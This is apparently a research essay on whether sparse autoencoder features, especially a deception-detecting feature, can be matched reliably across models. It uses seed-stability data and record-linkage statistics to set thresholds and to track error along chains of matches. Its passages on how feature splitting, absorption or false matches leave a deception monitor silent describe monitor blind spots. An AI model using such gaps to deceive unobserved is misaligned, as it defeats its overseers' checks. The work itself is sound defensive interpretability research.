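| Dictionary width | Features matched under a new seed | Share matched under a new seed | Share matched in every larger dictionary |
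|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The table largely reconciles the optimists' results with those of Paulo and Belrose. As the dictionary widens, the share of reproducible features falls, but their number rises. Even the 30 per cent shared in Llama 3 8B would be about 39,000 features. At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues trained a dictionary of only 15 features on a reasoning model, and 93.3 per cent of them matched across five seeds (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026).

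However, the theory's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls off as a power law with exponent 1.5, the number of atoms it guarantees grows only with the cube root of the dictionary's width, so making the dictionary eight times as wide only doubles the number. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theory guarantees. The theory also hasn't been tested on the residual streams of chat models, where the team's deception detector would have to work. An embedding model encodes text that someone else wrote, so it has no deception of its own to represent.

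Changing the training data also lowers agreement. SAEs of width 16,384 trained on different text datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Most seed studies, including those of Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, use the same data in the same order for every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match. Two dictionaries from different laboratories would probably share fewer features than these studies suggest, even for the same model.

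Peng and colleagues also matched features across their two models. At width 131,072, about 11,000 pairs had an activity correlation of at least 0.7, which is 8 per cent of each dictionary. This figure is not directly comparable with the 54.5 per cent in the table, which comes from a narrower dictionary and is based on cosine similarity. A usable baseline needs the same dictionary width and similarity measure as the comparison between models.

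### Rare features

A deception feature would seldom be active in ordinary text, so its match rate is probably lower than the overall rate. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent.

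It is less clear how well frequency predicts whether an individual feature will match. A standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. For matches across widths, frequency alone had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in Peng and colleagues' three widest source dictionaries. For matches across seeds, its AUROC was only 0.61 in Lim and colleagues' study. However, that study excluded the rarest features, those active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and frequency may matter most for these.

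### Broad features that split

Dictionaries of different sizes can disagree because of feature splitting, where one broad feature in the smaller dictionary becomes several narrow ones in the larger. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

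*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what a larger dictionary adds by inserting its features into a smaller one. A feature that lowers the reconstruction error carries new information, while one that raises it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary mostly lowered the error. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

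Other features in larger dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. For example, six features can describe any combination of three colours and three shapes, but two must be active at once. With nine features, one per combination, only one must be active. SAE training favours sparse codes, so it favours the nine when the dictionary has room. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large dictionary, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, fame and Germany. The second SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete list of indivisible features.

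Peng and colleagues think feature splitting is a middle stage as dictionaries get wider. In their 512-wide Gemini dictionary, one feature caught at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups, starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At width 2,048, the best feature for "a" caught all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in each other group, and those groups had their own features. At width 131,072, a broad "a" feature caught at least 93 per cent of every group and existed alongside the narrow ones. The drop in coverage at width 2,048 disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once. It is not known whether broad features also return in chat models.

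The middle stage is the dangerous one for a monitor, because a broad feature can stop activating on cases that a narrow feature covers. Researchers call this absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the usual training objective can reward it. Suppose a broad feature has direction f₁ and a narrow one, never active without it, has direction f₂. When both apply, the SAE can rebuild f₁ + f₂ by activating two features at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. If it instead stores f₁ + f₂ as the direction of the narrow feature, it can rebuild the same vector with that feature alone, for a total of 1, and the broad feature stays inactive. A "deception" feature could miss flattery, for example, because the dictionary has a separate feature for flattery.

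*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with width and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason dictionaries trained from different seeds learn different features. In their experiments, fewer features matched when they let more be active, which should reduce absorption, and more matched when they trained the dictionaries longer, which should increase absorption.

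### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

Two runs may also find the same subspace of activation space but describe it with different directions. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe the whole plane, so the plane alone doesn't determine which pair a run will find.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features spanned fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they occupied in one run closely approximated the subspace in other runs. They then built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, though it may not produce all of them.

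Lim and colleagues found that more crowded features were more stable. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, and it was the best single predictor of stability, with an AUROC of 0.816. They had predicted that crowded features would be less stable because a run could choose among many nearby directions.

The matches for crowded features look genuine, so these features probably don't recur more often just because there is always some neighbour, even a wrong one, above the 0.7 threshold. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a median of at most 0.03. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against a subspace explanation of their result. It doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable features, because the check covers only features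 that had a match. It is still unclear why crowded features recur more often.

Unstable features also seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, and the model's next-token predictions still suffered less. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned a "substring" 39 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for stable ones. But these are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is active only during deception could have almost no effect on average prediction and still be the one the team needs.

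### Repeating the dictionary before matching

The team should therefore train several dictionaries on A, with different seeds and preferably different data orders, and look for the deception feature in each. It should also check that the candidate features are active on the same labelled examples. If the feature doesn't recur across A's dictionaries, the team has no good reason to expect it in B and shouldn't carry it over.

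A few runs are usually enough to tell whether a feature is stable, because most features recur either nearly always or hardly ever. If runs are independent, a feature with a 95 per cent chance of reappearing will be in all of four extra dictionaries 81 per cent of the time, compared with about six times in a million for a feature with a 5 per cent chance. Lim and colleagues avoid the extra runs by predicting stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869. Their method is useful for screening thousands of features but too error-prone to establish whether one particular safety feature is stable.

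Even after a failed test, A may have a deception signal that is spread over a subspace which each run divides differently. A probe trained directly on A's labelled examples could still pick it up. A feature that passes may track something other than deception, such as role-play, which could recur just as reliably. Passing does help to rule out artefacts, since the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

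B also needs several dictionaries, because a single one may lack the matching feature by chance. If that feature appears in 60 per cent of runs on B, one dictionary will miss it 40 per cent of the time, but three independent ones will all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. But each extra dictionary also adds thousands of candidates, and so more chance matches.

The team could instead merge the runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief extra training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But choosing features by how often they recur tends to favour common ones, so the team would have to check that its deception feature was kept.

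## Setting thresholds with record linkage theory

Interpretability researchers mostly set the minimum score for a match by convention, but statisticians who link personal records have a theory for setting it. Record linkage is the task of deciding which records in different files refer to the same person when the files share no reliable identity number. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe an early computerised example from 1959, in which Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. No single item, such as a surname or a birthplace, was entirely reliable, but by combining them the program found about 98.3 per cent of the true matches, and only about 0.7 per cent of its links were wrong. The two files had 3.9 billion possible pairs, more than three times as many as two dictionaries of 32,768 features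 each.

### The Fellegi-Sunter method

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this approach into a general theory. They take one record from each file and write down how the two compare on every field. The resulting list, γ, is the comparison vector. Its entries can be as coarse as "name disagrees" or as fine as "name agrees and it is Brown". Each possible γ has two probabilities:

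m(γ) = the probability of γ if the two records belong to the same person

u(γ) = the probability of γ if they belong to different people

According to Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a linkage program from the UK Ministry of Justice, m mostly reflects the quality of the data and u reflects coincidence. Two records of one person might agree on date of birth 98 per cent of the time, with errors accounting for the rest. Two strangers might share a surname 0.5 per cent of the time. The weight of the evidence for a match is

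W(γ) = log₂(m(γ) / u(γ))

With base-2 logarithms, the weight is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds of a match. If the fields are independent both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs, their weights add up.

The analyst links a pair if its weight is above an upper threshold and rejects it if the weight is below a lower one. A person reviews the pairs in between. To place the thresholds, the analyst first chooses a tolerable false-match rate, which is the share of non-matching pairs that the rule links, and a tolerable missed-match rate, which is the share of matching pairs that it rejects. The analyst then sorts all possible comparison vectors by m/u, from highest to lowest. Starting at the top, the analyst adds up u until the sum reaches the allowed false-match rate, and puts the upper threshold there. For the lower threshold, the analyst starts at the bottom and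 adds up m until the sum reaches the allowed missed-match rate.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same comparison vectors and error rates leaves fewer pairs for review than this one. The theorem doesn't depend on how common matches are, because each error rate is calculated only among matches or only among non-matches. They point out that the frequency of matches would matter if the goal were to minimise the total number of errors. The theorem also assumes that m and u are known, and even the optimal rule works poorly when the compared fields carry little information.

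### Features as records

For features, the scores become the fields. The team cuts each score into bands, so that it can count how often each outcome occurs. Here is an invented example with two bands per score:

| Field | Agreement means | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | correlation above 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.00001 | +16.3 | −2.3 |
| Direction | cosine above 0.7 after alignment | 0.60 | 0.0001 | +12.6 | −1.3 |
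| Description | a language model answers "same" | 0.70 | 0.01 | +6.1 | −1.7 |

Agreement adds much more than disagreement takes away, because unrelated features rarely agree while true partners often disagree on something.

Fellegi and Sunter give the name field a weight of zero when the name is missing from either record. A correlation based on three tokens is close to missing data, so the team should likewise give it a weight near zero instead of counting it as agreement or disagreement. *SharedSAE* does this more crudely, by looking for a feature's best partner only among features that were active at least ten times.

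Agreement on a rare name also counts for more than agreement on a common one, with a weight of roughly log₂(1/frequency). If 30 of B's 32,768 features have descriptions that mention deception, a match on that word adds about 10 bits. That is more than the table's 6.1 bits for an average description, but the team can't use it to choose among the 30.

### How much evidence a match needs

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features give about 1.07 billion pairs. If 30 per cent of A's features have one partner each in B, about 9,830 of those pairs are true matches, and the prior odds of a match (the odds before looking at any score) are about 9 in a million. In bits, this is log₂(0.000009), or about −16.7. The probability p of a match follows from

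log₂(p / (1 − p)) = prior odds in bits + weight in bits

A probability of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits. The scores must therefore total 16.7 + 4.2, or about 21 bits, so the evidence must be about two million times as likely for a true pair as for a false one. If only 10 per cent of features had partners, the team would need 1.6 bits more. Each doubling of both dictionaries adds one bit to the requirement.

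In the invented example, the possible outcomes compare as follows:

| Fields that agree | Weight in bits | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35.0 | over 99.999% |
| Activity and direction | 27.1 | 99.9% |
| Activity and description | 21.1 | 95% |
| Direction and description | 16.4 | 43% |
| Activity only | 13.2 | 8% |

A correlation above 0.7 is 80,000 times as likely for true partners as for other pairs, but a match based on it alone is still probably false. Intuitions from ordinary record linkage can mislead here, because the prior odds there are much higher. In Splink's worked example, the prior odds are about 1 in 100, and 16 bits of evidence from names, date of birth, city and email address raise the probability of a match to 99.9 per cent. The same 16 bits would give two features a 40 per cent probability of being a match.

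Because the base rate is so low, even a very small false-match rate can make a sizeable share of the reported matches false. A test that is wrong only once per million non-matching pairs produces about 1,070 false matches. If it finds every true match, about a tenth of the matches it reports are false, and if it finds only half of them, nearly a fifth are. A false-match rate of 1 per cent, which would be respectable in most experiments, would produce more than 10 million false matches.

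### Estimating the probabilities

To use any of this, the team needs values for u, m and the prior.

The probability u is the easiest to estimate. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* recommends sampling random pairs, since nearly all of them are non-matches, and suggests at least 10 million pairs for a large dataset. For features, even a tiny share of true matches can inflate the estimate. Suppose that unrelated features pass a strict test once in a million pairs, and true partners pass it 80 per cent of the time. About seven in every million random pairs would then be true partners that pass, so the team would estimate u at eight in a million instead of one and undervalue the test by 3 bits. Shuffling B's tokens removes the true matches, but it makes the estimate too low because it also removes the ordinary reasons why different features are active together, such as a shared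 word. The right value probably lies between the two estimates.

Estimating the prior takes some guesswork. In Splink's tutorial, the user applies a few strict rules and guesses what share of the true matches they catch. If the rules find 7,000 pairs of features, all genuine, and the team thinks they catch 70 per cent of the true matches, the estimated total is about 10,000.

The hardest is m, because it describes matches that the team hasn't yet identified. The usual method without labels is expectation-maximisation (EM), which treats the pairs as a mixture of two groups. It starts from rough guesses for m, u and the share π of pairs that match, and repeats two steps:

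1. For each pair, compute the probability that it is a match, s = πm(γ) / (πm(γ) + (1 − π)u(γ)).
2. Set π to the average of s. Re-estimate m by counting the outcomes with each pair weighted by s, and u by counting them with each pair weighted by 1 − s.

The EM estimates usually converge quickly. In the Splink tutorial on finding duplicates among 1,000 records, one run took 12 iterations. But EM works poorly when matches are very rare. Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, repeats earlier advice that at least 5 per cent of the pairs should be matches. In the dictionary example, the share is less than 1/5,000 of that minimum.

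The alternative is to set thresholds using labelled pairs, which is probably necessary. Binette and Steorts report that linkage projects often miss their nominal error rates because of simplifying assumptions and estimation errors. When the US Census Bureau matched the 1990 census to a follow-up survey, staff set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. Belin and Rubin later used pairs of known status to calibrate the weights and thresholds.

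The team would have to label about 11 million random pairs of features to find 100 matches. It can instead sample pairs within bands of weight. If reviewers accept 150 of 200 pairs with weights between 20 and 22 bits, the probability of a match in that band is about 75 per cent, even if the model predicted a different figure. This method comes from Tepping's *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), which estimates the probability separately for each class of comparison.

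Feature labels have a weakness that census labels don't, because reviewers will be most certain about features with an obvious trigger, such as a percent sign. The values of m for those features may not hold for features related to deception. Fellegi and Sunter allow analysts to reuse probabilities on new files only if the files come from the same populations and the process that generates the records hasn't changed.

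A quick check is whether a feature could reach the threshold at all. Splink does this by comparing each record with itself, and in the tutorial 1.3 per cent of records fall short of a weight of 6.11 bits even when matched with themselves. For the deception feature, a fairer comparison is with its counterpart in another of A's dictionaries. If that pair can't reach 21 bits, the deception feature is unlikely to reach it with any feature in B.

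### Comparison with simpler rules

Most studies use a fixed cut-off, usually a cosine of 0.7. This suited Paulo and Belrose's experiment, where the distribution of cosines had two peaks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires both the encoder and the decoder cosine to pass the threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares dictionaries before and after developers remove some of a model's weights, reports results at five cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.7 as the main one. Reporting several cut-offs is good practice because readers can see how much the results depend on the threshold, but they still can't tell how many matches are false at each one.

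A cut-off of 0.7 can also let through more false matches than a comparison with random directions suggests. The false matches that matter come from related features, such as two features for different kinds of legal citation. Random directions essentially never reach the cut-off, because in 512 dimensions it is about 16 standard deviations from their average. Estimating how often related features produce false matches requires real non-matching pairs.

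Percentile rules adapt to the data but fix the number of matches in advance. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found no natural cut-off in any of its three metrics and set each threshold at the median for one layer. This does no harm in that study, because it sorts single features into groups and doesn't match them across models. But if the team ranked A's features by their best score in B and declared the top 30 per cent matched, it would get 9,830 matches even if A and B had nothing in common.

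The third common approach is a null test of whether a score is higher than chance would produce. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compared the correlations between two models' sparse features with those after a random permutation, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that both sets of correlations came from the same distribution. This shows that the dictionaries are related, but not which pairs match. For single pairs, a threshold that only one random pair in 1,000 exceeds would still give each feature in A about 33 chance partners in B. The team should therefore repeat the whole search on shuffled data and record the best score for each feature. This shows how often chance produces such a score, but the team also needs m and the prior to know whether a match is likely.

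The main advantage of the linkage method is that it makes these quantities explicit. But the reliability of the resulting probabilities depends on assumptions that hold less well for features than for people.

### Scores that repeat the same evidence

Adding weights is valid only if the fields are independent, and feature scores often aren't. Two unrelated features that are both active on the word "lie" may have a high correlation and similar descriptions because of that shared word. Suppose that among non-matching pairs with a correlation above 0.7, half also get the answer "same". Agreement on the description then adds 0.5 bits instead of 6.1, and the probability that a pair agreeing on activity and description is a match falls from 95 to 29 per cent.

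Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out how several scores are related for two dictionaries trained at the same place in one model. They measure a feature's effect by removing its contribution and recording the change in the output. If the output depends linearly on the activations, then

similarity of effect = similarity of activity × cosine between the two directions' effects on the output

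The similarity of effect can't be larger in size than the similarity of activity, so a high value is partly redundant with the activity score. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a feature's direction whether or not the feature is active. But its result depends on that direction, so it overlaps with the cosine instead.

Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activity similarity is 0, or the reverse, even in dictionaries that rebuild activations perfectly. This makes direction and activity a better pair of fields than activity and effect, though they may not be independent in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose's encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated, so counting them as two fields would overstate the evidence.

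Fellegi and Sunter thought the method fairly robust to such dependence if the files contain enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a later comparison by Xu and colleagues that partly supports this. Modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields discriminated poorly, but made little difference when they discriminated well. Three yes-or-no fields give only eight possible comparison vectors, so the team can avoid the assumption by estimating m and u directly for each vector, if it has enough labelled pairs.

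### Matches where there are none

EM assumes that there are two groups of pairs, so it separates the pairs into two clusters even if the files have no person in common. Farley and Gutman (2020) list this among the method's weaknesses in *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers*. For dictionaries, the second cluster might consist of pairs of features that respond to the same words. The team could check by running the same procedure on A's dictionary and one trained on a network with random weights. If EM finds thousands of matches there too, the matches between A and B need another explanation.

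Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, offer a way to estimate errors that needs neither labels nor independent fields. They count each record's neighbours, the records in the other file that resemble it closely enough to pass some test. A record has at most one true partner, so true partners add 0 or 1 to the count. False neighbours turn up at random, and their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If q is the average number of true neighbours and λ the average number of false ones, the probability that a given neighbour is the true partner is

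1 / (1 + λ/q)

For the test that is wrong once in a million pairs, λ is about 0.033. If 30 per cent of features have a partner and the test always finds it, q is 0.3 and the probability is 90 per cent. The team can't observe q and λ separately, but it can infer them from the distribution of neighbour counts. With these values, about 1 per cent of A's features would have two or more neighbours. If the average number of neighbours were the same but all of them were false, about 4 per cent would. The full model lets q and λ differ between groups of records. Features would need this because some are much more crowded than others.

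Dasylva and colleagues tried the method on two simulated registers of 32,000 people, which gave about as many pairs as the dictionary example. When the fields were independent, both their method and the conventional one had little bias, and the conventional one was usually more precise.

When applied to features, the method can't distinguish an orphan from a feature whose partner failed the test, because both lower q. It also wouldn't detect the problem if most features in A had exactly one false look-alike in B, such as a feature for the same word with a different role in the model, because the counts would look just like those from true partners.

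### Narrowing the candidates

Record linkers rarely compare every pair in full. They use blocking, which compares only records that agree on something like a postcode, or filtering, which drops pairs that look unlikely after a quick comparison. This saves computing time and makes matches a larger share of the remaining pairs. To raise that share to the recommended 5 per cent, the team could keep only the six best candidates for each feature in A.

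Murray tested this on 10,000 synthetic records, of which 1,000 were corrupted duplicates. Blocking on initials cut nearly 50 million pairs to 371,944. A filter requiring agreement on at least two of five fields then cut them to 34,896. Neither step lost a true match in this test. The estimated error rates were closer to the true rates with the filter than with blocking alone, even though the fields were not independent.

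The estimates then apply only to the pairs that the filter keeps. If the filter drops 20 per cent of the true partners and the matching rule misses 10 per cent of the rest, the team will estimate a missed-match rate of 10 per cent when the real one is 28 per cent. The false-match rate also changes meaning, because it becomes a share of only the remaining non-matches. With six candidates per feature, the same 1,070 false matches give a rate of 0.6 per cent instead of one in a million, even though the matching is no worse.

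A filter based on ordinary text could easily drop the deception feature's partner. Murray describes a useful safeguard, keeping any pair that passes at least one of several filters. The team could keep candidates that rank among the best by correlation, by direction or by activity on text about deception.

The overlap between two filters could also give an estimate of how many true matches both miss. If one filter keeps 6,000 true matches, another keeps 5,000, and 4,000 are in both, the estimated total is 6,000 × 5,000 / 4,000 = 7,500. Together the filters keep 7,000, so they miss about 500. This estimate again assumes independence, and Dasylva and colleagues warn that suitable pairs of filters usually don't exist. If both filters tend to miss the same rare features, the true number of missed matches is higher than the estimate.

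### One partner, several or none

The basic method judges each pair separately, which can lead to contradictions. Suppose that two features in B each have 23 bits of evidence for being the partner of A's deception feature. Each pair taken alone has a match probability of 98.7 per cent, but at most one can be right if features have only one partner. Taking that into account, the probability for candidate j is

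P(j) = (h/n)Kⱼ / (1 − h + (h/n)(K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ))

where h is the chance that the feature has a partner at all, n is the number of candidates and K is each candidate's m/u. Both candidates now come out at about 50 per cent, and the team knows that it has to look further.

*Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (McVeigh, Spahn and Murray, 2020) describes two ways to apply a one-to-one constraint to whole files. Jaro's method finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total weight, then drops pairs below a threshold. Bayesian methods put the constraint into the prior and estimate a probability for each link. These probabilities can show that another assignment was almost as good as the best one, but estimating them takes much more computing. Linking more than two files adds constraints, because the matches must also be consistent with one another.

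When linking records of people, the one-to-one constraint holds if neither file has duplicates. It may not hold for features. If B's dictionary has split A's deception feature in two, for example, both candidates are correct matches.

Two census records either refer to the same person or don't, even if nobody can tell, but whether two features match depends on the similarity measure. Splitting can make the answer ambiguous even for a single measure. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealised model of splitting, each of the narrower features is active on a separate part of the original's inputs. If a part carries a share w of the original's energy (its average squared activation), its activity similarity to the original is √w. Two equal halves each score 0.71, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the original has two matches. Three equal thirds each score 0.58, so the original appears to have no match even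 though its parts account for all of its activity.

Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace yes-or-no matches with a transport plan, a table of how each feature's energy is distributed over the features of the other dictionary. The plan keeps the total dissimilarity small while accounting for all the energy in both dictionaries. In the example with three parts, it would assign a third of the original feature's energy to each part. The plan must also assign an orphan's energy to some feature, so they report the fraction of energy that goes to partners above a chosen similarity. They also derive confidence intervals that treat whole documents as sampling units, which suits features that activate in bursts.

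This describes split features better, but the team still has to decide what to monitor. It could define the match by its purpose, as whatever set of features is active when B deceives. Each proposed match would then be clearly right or wrong, and the team could set the threshold accordingly. But checking the matches would require labelled examples from B, which the team doesn't have.

### Thresholds for a deception detector

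Fellegi and Sunter let the analyst choose the error rates. Tepping instead picks the action with the lowest expected cost for each pair. In one example, a magazine publisher had to match subscription orders to its list of subscribers. Clerks could link a pair, reject it, or provisionally treat it as a link or a non-link while they looked for more information. A wrong link cost $6.01 and a missed one $2.59. With these costs, the publisher should link a pair outright if the probability of a match is above 0.92 and reject it outright if the probability is below 0.19.

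Suppose that reviewing a pair always shows whether it is a match, and that the losses from a review, a false match and a missed match are R, F and M respectively. The team should then accept a pair without review if the probability that it is a match is above 1 − R/F, and reject it without review if that probability is below R/M.

In a survey of how many features A and B share, false matches and missed matches do about equal harm and partly cancel in the total. Reviewing a pair probably takes more effort than avoiding an error is worth, so the team uses no review band. It accepts a pair if a match is more likely than not, which takes 16.7 bits of evidence in the dictionary example.

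For the deception detector, a false match is much worse. The monitor on B would read the wrong feature and raise no alarm while B deceived, and the team might take the lack of alarms as evidence of honesty. A missed match leaves B without a carried-over detector, but the team knows that. If a false match is as bad as 1,000 reviews and a missed match as bad as 100, the team should accept a pair only if its match probability is above 99.9 per cent and reject it only if the probability is below 1 per cent. The review band then runs from 10.1 to 26.7 bits. A pair that agrees on activity and description, with 21.1 bits, would be accepted in the survey but go to a reviewer here.

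Reviewing such a wide band would take too much work for whole dictionaries, but it is manageable for one feature. If the feature has at most one partner and its match probabilities therefore sum to no more than 1, at most 100 candidates can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. The reviewers need new evidence, such as the effect of steering with each candidate, because rereading the examples that produced the score would mostly repeat its mistakes. Tepping notes a related limit in the subscription study, where at least two people judged each pair independently and the results still weren't definitive.

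How much each error matters also depends on what happens after the match. If the team tests every carried detector on B before relying on it, the test should catch many false matches. If that makes a false match only as bad as 20 reviews, a probability of 95 per cent is enough to accept a candidate. The lower threshold should stay where it is, because a partner that the team rejects at this stage never reaches the test.

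## How errors build up along a chain of matches

The methods so far test one match at a time, but the team has to match A with B, C and D. The safest plan is to match A directly with each of the others. This takes the same number of comparisons as a chain, three for four models and 49 for fifty. But models come out one after another, and by the time D is released, the developer may have withdrawn A, or another group may have made the first match and passed on only the result. The team then matches A to B, B to C and C to D, and has to work out how much of A's deception feature could be left at the end.

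### What two correlations guarantee about a third

Take one feature each from A, B and C, and record their values at the same tokens of the same text. Shift and rescale each set of values to mean 0 and variance 1, and call them x, y and z. With p = r(A,B) and q = r(B,C), the two outer features can be written as

x = p·y + √(1 − p²)·u

z = q·y + √(1 − q²)·v

Here u and v are the residuals, the parts of x and z that y doesn't predict. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither is correlated with y. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over tokens gives

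r(A,C) = pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) · r(u,v)

No correlation can be below −1, so

r(A,C) ≥ pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that the bound is tight, meaning that for any p and q some set of variables reaches it. Two links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the outer features, while two links of 0.7 guarantee only −0.02. Two equal links guarantee a positive correlation only if both exceed 1/√2 (about 0.707), which is slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.7.

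Longer chains are easier to analyze if each correlation is converted to an angle. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of values, and, as *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains, the angle between the first and last lists in a chain is at most the sum of the angles between neighboring lists. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of 25.8 degrees. Three such links can leave the first and last lists 77.5 degrees apart, a correlation of 0.216, and four can leave them 103 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.23. To guarantee a correlation of 0.7 between A and D after three equal links, the team would need about 0.965 at each link.

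Two rarely active features can't have a strongly negative correlation, because both are zero most of the time. The lowest correlation they can have in practice is about zero, and this is easy to reach. Suppose model A has a feature for deception, model C has one for fiction, and model B has a single broad feature that covers both equally. Each narrow feature then has a correlation of about 0.71 with B's feature, for the same reason that each half of a split feature does with the whole. A cut-off of 0.7 accepts both matches, even though A's feature and C's are never active together.

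The bound also has conditions that are easy to break. Both correlations must come from the same inputs. If the team measures A against B on chat transcripts and B against C on news articles, B's feature could be responding to different things in the two sets, and the bound doesn't apply to A and C. The links must also use the same measure. Suvorikova and colleagues show that similarities of direction, activity and effect are each a cosine between vectors of length one, so the angle rule works for any one of them, but not for a chain that mixes them. Finally, the correlations are estimates. If two links that measured 0.9 are really 0.8, the guaranteed minimum correlation between A and C falls from 0.62 to 0.28.

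### When multiplying the correlations is reasonable

If the residuals u and v are uncorrelated, the second term disappears and r(A,C) is pq. Two links of 0.9 then give 0.81 and three give 0.73, while two links of 0.7 give 0.49. These values are far higher than the bound. *When is correlation transitive* proves that pq is also the average value of r(A,C) if x, y and z are random directions with the given correlations.

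Dictionary features are not random directions, so the accuracy of the product rule depends on what the residuals contain. If the parts of A's and C's features that B's feature misses are unrelated, the product rule is about right. If A and C share something that B lacks, perhaps because one developer trained both on similar data, the residuals are positively correlated and the product is too low. If A's and C's features are different parts of one broad feature in B, as in the fiction example, the residuals are negatively correlated and the product is too high. The team can't tell which case applies from the correlations along the chain.

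Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, worked out how wrong the product rule can be. They imagine an analyst who wants to show that two variables are related and links them through a chain of regressions. For n variables whose two ends have a true correlation of r, the largest correlation that the chain can suggest is

(cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹

In a chain of three variables, the product of the correlations between neighbors can be as high as 0.5 even when the first and last variables are uncorrelated. For the team's four models, the formula allows a product of up to 0.65 when the features in A and D are uncorrelated, and this maximum approaches 1 as the chain grows. A longer chain can therefore be weaker evidence that its ends match than a shorter chain with the same product.

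They also found that selection pushes the result towards this limit. Using health statistics from many countries, they took urban population and deaths from liver cancer, which had a correlation of 0.05, and looked for the middle variable that gave the largest product. With ten candidates the product was still modest, but with hundreds it approached 0.5, and coal consumption alone gave 0.43. A team that tries many intermediate models and keeps the path with the highest product is making much the same kind of selection, unlike a team that matches A to B and then B to C without looking ahead. The product rule is therefore suitable for planning, as a rough estimate of what a chain might deliver, but a claim that a particular detector works in D needs either the bound or a direct measurement.

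### Chains of yes-or-no matches

Thresholds turn the scores into yes-or-no matches, so the chain's reliability depends on the probability that every match is right. If five links are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. At the same rate, the team's three links give 86 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of a chain of five, the team would need each link to be right 99 per cent of the time. A later error is very unlikely to repair an earlier one, because it would have to lead from the wrong feature back to the right one among tens of thousands.

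Links that share a model are not independent. Two of the five links involve model B, and if B's sparse autoencoder is badly trained, both could be much less reliable than average. If those two are each right 60 per cent of the time and the other three 95 per cent, the whole chain is right only 31 per cent of the time. Finding that one of B's links is wrong should also make the team doubt the other.

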